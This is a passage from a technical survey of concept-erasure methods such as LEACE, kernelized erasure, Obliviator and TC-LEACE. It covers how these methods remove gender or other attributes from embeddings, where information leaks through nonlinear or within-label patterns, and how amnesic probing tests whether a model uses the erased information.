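| Erased vectors, before refitting | 77.3% | 0.084 | 0.392 |
| Erased vectors, after refitting | 78.1% | 0.158 | not reported |

In the middle row, removing a single direction cut the gap by more than half and lowered accuracy by two points. Refitting the classifier then undid about two thirds of that improvement, leaving the gap only 20% smaller than at the start.

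The last two rows use the same vectors and differ only in the classifier. The information that the refitted classifier used to treat men and women differently was therefore already in the vectors when the gap was 0.084. The old classifier had not learned to use it, because its weights were fitted to the vectors before the edit. So the low gap was partly due to the mismatch between the old classifier and the edited vectors.

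This does not contradict the theorem. Equal means ensure that any linear score has the same average for all men as for all women. The TPR gap compares men and women within a profession, and He and colleagues proved that the two kinds of equality conflict whenever profession and gender are associated. Suppose that 80% of the men in a dataset are surgeons and 20% are nurses, with the shares reversed for women. A score that averaged 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, regardless of gender, would average 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women, which guarding rules out. To keep the one-point difference between professions for both genders, the score must average 0.6 lower for men than for women in the same profession. More generally, if a linear score on linearly guarded vectors distinguishes the professions on average, its averages for men and women must differ within at least one profession.

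Gender can also leak through the choice among many professions. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) showed that a classifier with two possible answers cannot reveal a linearly guarded property through its decisions, at least under a simplifying assumption about its probabilities, but that one with more answers can. If women occupy the upper right and lower left quarters of a square and men the other two, no straight line separates the genders. A linear classifier with four professions can still assign one to each quarter, so that the predicted profession reveals the gender. This is possible because each profession's score is linear in the vector, but picking the highest of several scores is not. The argument for INLP, that a retrained final layer could not take gender into account, omitted this step.

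In the surgeon example, the forced difference works against male surgeons, the reverse of the original bias. The published gap is a root mean square, which has no sign, so the rebound could in principle be a new bias rather than the old one. The R-LACE experiments suggest that it was mostly the old one. They used the same biographies and frozen BERT vectors, and retrained the profession classifier after removing one direction. Accuracy in predicting gender dropped from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below what always guessing the more common gender would achieve, but the TPR gap fell only from 0.145 to 0.109. The gap's correlation with the share of women in a profession was still 0.680, down from 0.813, so the classifier still did worse on people whose gender was rare in their profession.

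When the researchers first trained BERT itself to predict professions, making gender harder to predict barely reduced unequal treatment. R-LACE cut the accuracy of gender prediction from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the TPR gap only fell from 0.123 to 0.117, a change well within the variation between runs.

INLP and mean projection had narrowed the gap for BERT much more when they erased gender separately for each profession, even with a retrained classifier. This fits the idea that differences within professions cause much of the rebound. The evidence is only suggestive, because these methods also removed many more directions and the experiments differed in other ways.

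LEACE removed linear information about gender from the data used to fit it, so no linear predictor of gender can achieve a lower expected loss on that data than a constant guess. But most of the apparent reduction in the bias of profession decisions came from hiding the bias, which returned when a new classifier was trained on the vectors. Most recipients of such vectors would train a new classifier too. An employer building a screening program would do so, and the relevant gap for that employer is 0.158.

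## What linear erasure leaves behind (2022–2026)

LEACE defeats linear predictors by giving every group the same average vector. But groups with the same average can still differ in other ways. For example, if group A lies at −1 and +1 on a line and group B at −3 and +3, with equally many examples at each point, both groups average zero. Logistic regression then learns a constant and gives every example a 50% chance of belonging to group B. Yet the rule "group B if $|x|$ is greater than 2" classifies every example correctly. A neural network can compute $|x|$ with only two hidden units, by adding one that outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise to one that does the same with $-x$.

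Even a linear rule can partly separate the two groups here. Assigning every point above 2 to group B is correct 75% of the time, because it misclassifies only the examples at −3. This is consistent with the LEACE theorem, which limits a predictor's expected loss, not the accuracy of every linear rule.

Real word vectors also contain nonlinear patterns that reveal gender. A small neural network had already recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) tried an SVM with an RBF kernel on the same GloVe data, and it reached 94.4% after INLP and 92.5% after R-LACE. A linear SVM reached only 55.0% and 53.8%. The INLP paper had reported in a footnote that an RBF classifier performed at chance. That result now seems best explained by a poorly set kernel.

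### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

An obvious repair is to give the eraser the same curved features that the classifier uses. Kernels make this practical. A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors, and its value equals the dot product of two longer lists of features, one computed from each vector. On the line, let the features be $x$ and $x^2$. The second feature is then 1 for group A and 9 for group B, so a linear eraser can remove that difference.

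Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, turned this idea into a method with three steps:

1. Compute 1,024 numbers for each vector that approximate the kernel's features. The full list may be infinitely long.
2. Play the R-LACE game on these features and delete the one direction that best predicts gender.
3. Train a neural network to convert each original vector into a new one of the same length, whose kernel features match the edited features.

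The last step is necessary because the edited features are not themselves a word vector that another program could use.

Before the edit, every kernel classifier recovered gender from GloVe vectors with more than 99% accuracy. Afterwards, classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for RBF kernels and 75% for Laplace kernels (a relative of RBF that measures distance differently). The protection was therefore incomplete even against matching classifiers, perhaps because the network in step 3 only approximates the edited features. The edit gave hardly any protection against other classifiers. A polynomial classifier with different settings recovered gender with 98% accuracy from vectors edited with a polynomial kernel, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. Combining several kernels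 did not help.

A second example on the line shows how this can happen. Let group A be spread evenly over the points −7, −1, 1 and 7, and group B over −5 and 5. Both groups have a mean of zero and a mean square of 25, so by the LEACE theorem no predictor that is linear in $x$ and $x^2$ can beat a constant guess. But the fourth powers average 1,201 in group A and 625 in group B, and the rule "group B if $|x|$ is between 3 and 6" separates the groups perfectly. A kernel with different settings supplies other features, which the eraser did not change.

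WEAT, the association test from 2017, missed all of this. When Ravfogel and colleagues used it to measure how science and arts words were associated with first names, the effect size fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one. By that measure the edit had removed about half of the bias, but a neural network could still predict gender from the embedding of almost every word.

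Iskander and colleagues avoided choosing a kernel by letting a neural network find the boundary. Their method trains a network $f$ whose output is positive for one gender and negative for the other, and then moves every vector towards the surface where the output is zero:

$$x\;\leftarrow\;x-\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest. With a linear classifier, the formula reduces to INLP's projection. In the first example on the line, the network would compute $f(x)=|x|-2$, and the update would move −1 and −3 to −2, and 1 and 3 to 2. Both groups would then occupy the same two points. The update would preserve the sign of $x$, which is unrelated to the group.

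The procedure works less well on high-dimensional data, so the method repeats it with new networks. On the GloVe data, this lowered the RBF classifier's accuracy to 69.9%, compared with 96.2% after kernelized erasure, and hardly changed the vectors' agreement with human judgements of word similarity. This is an improvement, but the accuracy is still about 20 points above chance.

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues suggested that linear erasure may be enough for neural networks, because interpretability research has found features in linear subspaces of their internal vectors. This argument concerns how networks use their own vectors. It doesn't show that linear erasure is enough when somebody else receives the vectors and trains a new nonlinear classifier on them.

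### Aiming at independence instead of at a classifier

An eraser can also try to make the vectors statistically independent of gender, so that men's and women's vectors have the same distribution and no classifier could tell them apart. Measuring every possible form of dependence is difficult, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) still described the problem as largely open. The paper's method learns projections that match the groups' distributions.

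Several recent methods use a measure called the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It looks for pairs of smooth functions, one of the vector and one of the label, that rise and fall together, and adds up the squared strengths of all such links. Researchers estimate it from $n$ examples as

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)$$

where $K$ contains the kernel's similarity for each pair of vectors, $L$ contains a 1 for each pair with the same label and a 0 for the others, and $H$ subtracts averages. The trace multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. HSIC is large if similar vectors tend to have the same label.

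For two equally large groups, the formula gives one eighth of the squared distance between the groups' averages in the kernel's feature space, so it directly extends the condition behind LEACE. With the plain feature $x$, the first example on the line scores zero. With the feature $x^2$, the averages are 1 and 9, so the score is $64/8=8$. An RBF kernel has infinitely many features, and two groups have the same average on all of them only if their distributions are identical. An HSIC of zero with such a kernel therefore means independence. In practice, researchers estimate HSIC from a finite sample with a few thousand random features, so a measured value near zero is only evidence of independence.

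*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduced an eraser that uses HSIC and works in rounds. In each round, a small neural network first transforms the vectors to lower their HSIC with gender while keeping it high with the original vectors, the round's input and, if available, the task labels. The method then searches for functions of the new vectors that track this useful information but have no covariance with gender, and passes their values to the next round. Kernelized erasure removed gender from one set of features but did not remove nonlinear patterns within them, whereas Obliviator requires that gender stay undetectable even after someone applies another kernel to its output.

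Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with five earlier methods on BERT vectors for three datasets: the *Bias in Bios* biographies and two sets of tweets labelled by race. When they first trained BERT on the task, the attribute could still be predicted after the best earlier method, with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above that of always guessing the majority class. Without that training, the gap was 8 to 12 points. Obliviator brought accuracy close to the majority-class level on all three datasets.

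### When the probe is what failed

These comparisons are only as reliable as the classifiers used to detect the attribute. Earlier work had often used one neural network with a software library's default settings. Akbari and colleagues ran ten classifiers on each set of vectors and reported the highest accuracy. Three were networks with two hidden layers, trained from different random starting points, and seven were RBF SVMs with different settings.

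One of their side experiments shows why this is prudent. They built a simpler eraser, a single deep network without the repeated rounds. The neural probes found nothing in its output, but an RBF SVM recovered gender from the same vectors with about 80% accuracy. They then compressed the vectors with the second step of their method and retrained the neural probes, which did about as well as the SVM. The uncompressed vectors had therefore contained gender information that the neural probes failed to learn.

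The experiment used the team's own simplified eraser, so it doesn't show that any particular published success was false. It does show that a neural probe can score at chance because its training failed, and readers can't tell whether this happened if a paper reports only one such probe. Akbari and colleagues added another check by testing whether a network with five hidden layers could memorise the gender labels of its training examples. As erasure progressed, even its training accuracy fell to near chance, which is harder to attribute to a failure to generalise to new data.

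### What complete erasure costs

Making representations independent of an attribute can hurt task performance when the attribute and the task are associated. Akbari and colleagues varied this association in a set of tweets, as the INLP team had, and erased race until their best classifier could predict it with only 55% accuracy.

| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
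|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The researchers attribute the growing loss to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the true dependence. That may explain part of the loss, but some of it is arithmetic. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 80% of one group's tweets are happy but only 20% of the other's. A classifier whose predictions are independent of group must label the same share of tweets happy in both. If it labels 50% happy, it mislabels at least 30% of each group's tweets. Any other share between 20% and 80% lowers the minimum error in one group by as much as it raises it in the other. On data with this skew, no eraser that achieves full independence can allow more than 70% accuracy.

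The loss of accuracy also depends on the model that produced the vectors. On the biographies, when Obliviator could use the profession labels, accuracy at predicting profession fell only a little for vectors from a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, much less than for BERT's. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between erasing gender and keeping accuracy partly reflects how each model mixes gender with profession.

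Obliviator's erasure narrows the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognises their profession (the TPR gap). With an unmodified BERT, the gap fell from 0.157 to 0.046. This required a new classifier, because Obliviator's output has a different number of dimensions from BERT's. After LEACE, retraining the classifier had brought the gap back to 0.158. Lower accuracy is unlikely to account for a 70% reduction, although it can narrow the gap if the classifier recognises fewer people of either gender.

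### An autoencoder that receives the gender label

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a simpler way to keep the useful information. Their method trains two networks together. An encoder $e$ turns the original vector $x$ into a code $z$. A decoder $d$ receives the code and the person's gender $c$, and has to reconstruct $x$. Training minimises

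$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|x_i-d(e(x_i),c_i)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\widehat{\text{HSIC}}(e(x),c)$$

The decoder already has the gender label, so storing gender in the code doesn't improve the reconstruction, and the HSIC term penalises it. Everything else about $x$ has to pass through the code, or the reconstruction gets worse. The method needs no task labels.

In the first example on the line, the sign of $x$ is a perfect code. It is independent of the group, because $x$ is positive half of the time in both groups. A decoder given the sign and the group can also reconstruct $x$ exactly, since a negative $x$ in group B must be −3.

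Simai and colleagues proved that such a solution is the best possible. Write $H$ for uncertainty and $I(X;Z)$ for the amount by which knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the original vector. If the code is a function of the vector and is independent of gender, then

$$I(X;Z)=H(X\mid C)-H(X\mid Z,C)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about $x$ that remains when both the code and gender are known. Perfect reconstruction makes this term zero, so the expression reaches the largest value possible for any code independent of gender. On the line, $x$ contains two bits of information, of which the group accounts for one and the sign preserves the other.

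The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because one of its premises is independence from gender, which already prevents any classifier from recovering gender. The theorem adds that nothing else has been lost. It does not guarantee that training will reach perfect reconstruction or independence, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge.

They also assume that $x$ is produced from gender and a second factor, independent of gender, that contains everything else. Biographies violate this assumption, because profession belongs to "everything else" and is associated with gender. To test the effect of this violation, the researchers generated artificial data with three hidden coordinates and made one of them increasingly dependent on the concept. A neural probe never predicted the concept from the code better than chance. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable, and only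 the dependent one became harder to recover as the link grew stronger. This is about the mildest failure one could hope for, but the data were far simpler than text.

On BERT's vectors for the biographies, the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at about 74%, while the gender probe scored about 56%. Always guessing "male" would score 53.7%. At similar gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 61% when it used profession labels and about 56% when it did not. The autoencoder also did better than Obliviator on vectors from GPT-2, DeepSeek and Llama. With Llama, however, profession accuracy was 81% but gender accuracy was still 63%, nine points above always guessing "male".

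The size of the advantage is somewhat uncertain. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration from five random starting points and reported the one with the best trade-off, so a typical run would do a little worse. They say they applied the same protocol to every method, and a lead of 13 to 18 points is too large to dismiss as a lucky starting point. Their main comparison used only neural probes, each trained three times, although Obliviator's side experiment showed that an SVM can find what such probes miss. An appendix adds further probes and a separate test of independence.

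The same paper also tests whether an edit removes an attribute or only hides it. Saillenfest and Lemberger had criticised earlier nonlinear erasers for learning functions that can be undone, since anyone who undoes the edit recovers the attribute. Simai and colleagues tried this on internal vectors of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, with the toxicity of a prompt as the attribute. New probes detected toxicity with 86.8% accuracy in the untouched vectors and 71.3% after MiMiC, a method that matches the averages and covariances of the two groups. When the researchers applied the inverse of MiMiC's formula, accuracy rose back to 84.9%. The autoencoder compresses each vector to 512 numbers and has no inverse, so accuracy stayed at 77.1%. A team that tested only the edited vectors would have ranked MiMiC first.

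### Leakage among people with the same label

Obliviator and the autoencoder both try to make vectors independent of gender across the whole dataset. LEACE's goal of guarding an attribute across the whole dataset has a limit that He and colleagues had already proved. When the task and the attribute each have two values and are associated, an edit that meets this goal and keeps a linear signal for the task must still leak the attribute within at least one task label.

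The table fills in the earlier example of surgeons and nurses. Men are group 1 and surgeons have task label 1, so 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have that label. Before the edit, the score averaged 0 for label 0 and 1 for label 1 in both groups. The eraser has lowered every score in group 1 by 0.6:

| | Task label 0 | Task label 1 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0 | 1 | $0.8\times0+0.2\times1=0.2$ |
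| Group 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | $0.2\times(-0.6)+0.8\times0.4=0.2$ |

The edit made the overall averages match, but it also created leakage. The groups now differ by 0.6 within each label, where they had not differed before.

It also made the task harder. The two most common kinds of example, group 1 with label 1 and group 0 with label 0, now average 0.4 and 0, so the distance between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. The distance between the two rare kinds has grown to 1.6, but they contribute much less to overall performance.

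The general argument splits the covariance between the vectors $E$ and the attribute $Z$ into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(E,Z)=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

Here $q$ is the share of examples with task label 1. For each label $w$, $c_w$ is the covariance of vectors and attribute among examples with that label, $\rho_w$ is the share of them with the attribute, and $\mu_w$ is their average vector. LEACE makes the left side zero. If the task and the attribute are associated and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ still differ, the last term is not zero, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ cannot both be zero. In the table, with equally large groups, the first two terms add up to −0.096 and the third is 0.096.

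The same conflict arises with stronger erasers. He and colleagues proved a matching result for full independence. If an edited vector is independent of the attribute overall but still contains information about an associated task, it must depend on the attribute within at least one task label. So an eraser that keeps information about profession cannot make the vectors for men and women overlap perfectly both across all biographies and within each profession. The proof covers two-valued tasks. Exceptions are possible for a task with 28 professions, but nothing suggests that real data are among them.

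Leakage within labels can also occur without any association. For example, women could lie at +1 and men at −1 among nurses, with the positions reversed among surgeons.

He and colleagues responded by changing the target. Their eraser, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), applies the LEACE formula to $c_0$ and $c_1$ and leaves the third term alone:

$$r(E)=E-\Sigma^{1/2}P_C\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(E-\mu)$$

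$P_C$ projects onto the directions of $c_0$ and $c_1$ in whitened coordinates, so the method removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires the attribute and task labels for every example, but the fitted formula also works on unlabeled vectors. Someone who receives the vectors can still use the task information in them to guess the attribute, as anyone who knew the task label could. The method removes only the additional attribute information that is linearly available in the vectors, and its guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit it.

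### Faces and chest X-rays

The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the attribute was whether the image showed a chest tube, a sign that the patient has had invasive treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The scores are again ranking probabilities, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The vectors in the table come from RAD-DINO, a vision model trained on chest X-rays.

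| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, an attacker comparing patients with the same diagnosis can still rank a patient with a tube above one without 77% of the time. Two common checks would miss this. A linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE scores exactly 0.5, as it must. An attacker who has only the vectors scores 0.804, less than the 0.886 that the true diagnosis alone would allow, so the vectors seem to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

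TC-LEACE barely changes this leakage and restores roughly three quarters of the performance that the linear classifier lost under LEACE. It looks clearly worse than LEACE in the third row because that row includes what can be inferred from the diagnosis itself. The linear attacker in the last row also does slightly better after TC-LEACE, but only on images without a collapsed lung, where the eraser had only about 100 images with a tube to learn from. The neural network had lost little performance under LEACE, because LEACE had hidden most of the diagnostic signal from linear classifiers without removing it. Linear erasure therefore mainly harms the performance of linear classifiers, and it protects only against linear attackers.

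Most of the remaining leakage in this test is ordinary nonlinear leakage, and the effect described by the theorem is real but small. To isolate that effect, the researchers fitted the erasers on the same vectors they later attacked, which rules out errors from limited data. A linear attacker given the diagnosis then scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Each test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, so the evidence for that group is limited.

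The results were similar in a wider test on face images, which covered 85 pairs of attributes and four vision models. After LEACE, linear probes scored close to chance on new people's vectors, but neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. Among faces with the same task label, attackers still scored between 0.860 and 0.900, so LEACE left more than nine tenths of the original leakage. TC-LEACE lowered that score by less than 0.01. It helped linear classifiers with the task only when the two attributes were strongly associated, and over all 85 pairs its advantage did not pass the significance test the team had set in advance.

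One defence that other researchers had proposed for medical images would have made patients' treatment histories easier to find in the X-ray vectors. It subtracts from each vector the part that a regression on the attribute explains. For an attribute with two values, this is the Oracle LEACE formula, which needs the attribute of every patient whose vector it edits. On the X-rays it shifts the groups by their whole average difference, including the part due to the diagnosis, much like the shift of 0.6 in the table of invented scores. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network's score for detecting a tube rose by 0.066 to 0.142 above its score on the unedited vectors, depending on the vision model.

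## Whether a model uses the information that remains

If a neural network can detect a chest tube from the vector representing an X-ray, the vector contains that information. But a diagnostic system that receives the same vector may not use it. Showing that a system's behaviour depends on a property therefore requires different evidence from showing that the property can be recovered from a representation.

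Suppose a classifier separates surgeons from nurses with the score $2x_1+0x_2$, where $x_1$ holds profession and $x_2$ holds gender. A probe can recover gender from $x_2$ without error, but the classifier doesn't use gender, because changing $x_2$ doesn't change the score. If an employer then retrains the classifier on past decisions that favoured men, $x_2$ may get a nonzero weight. Whether a system uses a property depends on that particular system, while recoverability limits what any future system could do with the vectors.

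Language models also contain information that does not reach their output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the model's final internal vector, one step before the output, identified the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing.

The opposite inference is safer, because a system that receives only a vector cannot use a property that no classifier of any kind can recover from that vector. Linear guarding is not enough for this conclusion, since it rules out only linear classifiers and most systems have nonlinear layers.

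### A debiased embedding that made a classifier less fair

One way to study whether a model uses the remaining information is to train a working system on debiased vectors. Prost and colleagues did this with the *Bias in Bios* biographies, training an occupation network and a gender probe for both ordinary GloVe and debiased vectors. They measured the gap in true positive rate (TPR) as the absolute difference between men and women, averaged over the 28 occupations.

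| Input | Profession accuracy | TPR gap | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| GloVe, gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| "Strong" debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing widened the gap by 31%. Prost and colleagues attribute this to gendered words like "he" and "she", which the method leaves unchanged. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and with ordinary GloVe vectors their gender components act as noise that obscures the signal from the gendered words. Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' gender components to zero, which makes that signal clearer.

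Hard debiasing can make a person's gender easier to infer from a biography. Suppose a biography has one pronoun, which contributes +0.4 or −0.4 along the gender direction, and 19 neutral words whose components vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Together the neutral words add noise with a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{19}\approx0.44$. If the noise follows a normal curve, the sign of the total matches the person's gender about 82% of the time. After hard debiasing, the 19 words contribute nothing, so the sign is always right.

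The real biographies fit this account. The gender component averaged over all words was −0.166 for men's biographies and −0.138 for women's, but the two groups overlapped so much that this average predicted any one person's gender poorly. The gendered words alone separated the groups clearly.

Strong debiasing removes the exemption by projecting every word, including "he" and "she", and also gives both words of an equalised pair the same vector. This narrowed the gap by 24% with almost no loss of accuracy. Projection without the equalising step left a gap of 0.103, still wider than with plain GloVe, presumably because "he" and "she" also differ in other dimensions.

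The evidence for the explanation is good but not conclusive. The gender probe improved by only two points after hard debiasing, and the paper gives one figure per embedding and doesn't measure variation between training runs. Gonen and Goldberg found gender cues in the neutral words, whereas the harm here seems to have come from gendered words that the method preserved on purpose.

### Bias in sentences without gendered words

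A test for bias in neutral words has to leave out gendered words. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) does this with sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". Here "they" refers to the nurse, which fits a stereotype about women and beauty. Swapping the two occupations gives a sentence that goes against the stereotype. A system is biased if it resolves "they" correctly more often in sentences that fit the stereotype than in those that go against it.

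Dawkins trained a coreference system on five embeddings and measured the gap on these sentences and on WinoBias, the older test with "he" and "she". One embedding, RAN-GloVe, uses the method from *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, which pushes apart words that are close because of gender. The last column shows the result when the system's training text also included sentences with the gendered words swapped.

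| Embedding | Gender recovered by RBF SVM | WinoBias gap | SoWinoBias gap | SoWinoBias gap, swapped text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 29.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Hard debiasing | 94.6% | 7.4 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 99.4% | 2.3 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN-GloVe | 96.0% | 19.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| INLP | 74.8% | 10.0 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

How easily gender could be recovered from the embeddings was a poor predictor of the system's bias. GN-GloVe nearly closed the WinoBias gap, and it also nearly closed the SoWinoBias gap when used with the swapped text. Yet an SVM could still recover gender for 99.4% of its words. On an older coreference system that used only static vectors, RAN-GloVe had reduced the WinoBias gap to 0.4 points. INLP hid gender best but had the widest SoWinoBias gap. Dawkins concludes that linear guarding is neither sufficient nor necessary for removing this kind of bias from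 the system.

However, a major weakness of the experiment is that the coreference system also received contextual vectors from another model, ELMo, and Dawkins did not edit those vectors. The system could have learned the link between "nurse" and "beautiful" from them, no matter how well INLP had cleaned the static vectors. The jump from 14.3 to 27.0 for hard debiasing is also odd and suggests that results may vary a lot between training runs.

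### Do embedding scores predict bias in applications?

Many debiasing researchers reported lower WEAT scores and assumed that applications would become fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made word2vec and FastText vectors less or more biased by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They avoided projection methods because the 2019 experiments had shown that these leave a word's neighbours largely unchanged. They computed WEAT for each version, then trained a system on the vectors to resolve coreference in English or detect hate speech in English or Spanish.

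The clearest relationship was a moderate positive correlation for coreference with word2vec. That correlation disappeared with FastText, and hate speech detection showed no consistent correlation in either language. The choice of embedding algorithm could reverse the direction of the bias. Before any modification, English hate speech detectors using FastText had 10 points higher precision on abuse aimed at men than on abuse aimed at women. With word2vec trained on the same tweets, precision was 4 points lower on abuse aimed at men.

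Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the intrinsic and extrinsic scores had measured different biases. WEAT's mathematics and arts test has little to do with whether a coreference system will link "he" to "secretary". They created 45 versions of each embedding and calculated WEAT with the occupations and pronouns from the coreference test. The correlation with coreference bias was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard word lists.

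This supports using WEAT for one task, with some reservations. Katô and Miyao also used the matched words to modify the vectors, so the improvement doesn't come from the better measurement alone. For hate speech, matched lists still gave correlations of only −0.23 to 0.33. When WEAT was zero, the coreference system still had a gap of about 10 points. An embedding score can help predict bias in an application that relies on the same associations, but a score of zero doesn't show that the application is fair.

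Results for language models are also mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites studies that found weak correlations between a model's own biases and its behaviour on tasks after fine-tuning, and others that found stronger correlations when users adapt a model by prompting. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured the biases and the behaviour with the same metrics and found that biases from pretraining can carry over to prompted tasks.

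### Erasing a property and watching the output

Training a new system shows what that system does with the vectors. To find out what an existing model uses, researchers can erase a property inside it and see whether its output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which learns by predicting words, in four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to check that the property, such as part of speech, is recoverable from BERT's vectors.
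2. Erase it with INLP.
3. Pass the edited vectors to the rest of the model, which stays as it was, and count how often it still predicts the right word.
4. Repeat step 3 after removing the same number of random directions instead.

The last step is necessary because almost any damage to a vector makes predictions worse. Only the extra loss counts as evidence that the model uses the property:

$$\text{effect}=\text{accuracy}(P_{\text{random}}\,h)-\text{accuracy}(P_{\text{property}}\,h)$$

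Here $h$ is BERT's vector, and each $P$ removes the same number of directions. In the experiments below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any edit was about 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
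| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could predict with 85.1% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, yet removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Coarse part of speech was only slightly easier to recover, but removing it lowered word prediction accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no detectable relationship with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

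When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT and had it predict hidden words, its accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In their examples, the model replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". It seems to have lost the information it used to predict where a grammatical word belonged.

If erasing a property doesn't damage a model's predictions, that is weaker evidence about whether the model uses it, because the model can rebuild what was erased. When the researchers erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered it with accuracy only 5.7 to 12.7 points below normal. INLP had removed what a linear classifier could find, but the nonlinear layers that followed made the information available to a linear classifier again. A later layer may also not use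 a property that earlier layers have already used. Erasing phrase boundaries, for example, had the largest effect in the middle layers.

### The same test with smaller edits

BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them leaves very little to study. The team that developed LEACE reran the part-of-speech experiment to see whether LEACE, which removed 17 dimensions where INLP removed 360, would produce the same result.

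Erasing part of speech hurt word prediction most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. LEACE edits up to layer 8 changed little. A linear probe recovers part of speech best in earlier layers, so the layers where the information is easiest to find differ from those where erasing it most harms word prediction.

The disagreement over layers may be partly due to the control. In the rerun, the random projection removed only as many dimensions as LEACE did, not the 360 that INLP removed. The original study subtracted the effect of removing as many random directions as INLP did, and there INLP also pointed to layer 11. So the peak at layer 6 may partly reflect that BERT's performance suffers most at that layer when it loses about half its dimensions, whichever they are.

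Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three properties with matched controls throughout. Each cell gives word prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
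|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

INLP failed the control for two of the three properties, since removing random directions did more damage than INLP did. Mean projection and LEACE passed for all three, which supports the claim that BERT uses this information. But the effect is much smaller than the first study suggested. For coarse part of speech, it was about 4 points with LEACE, compared with 28 in 2020. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues count 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning mean projection or LEACE.

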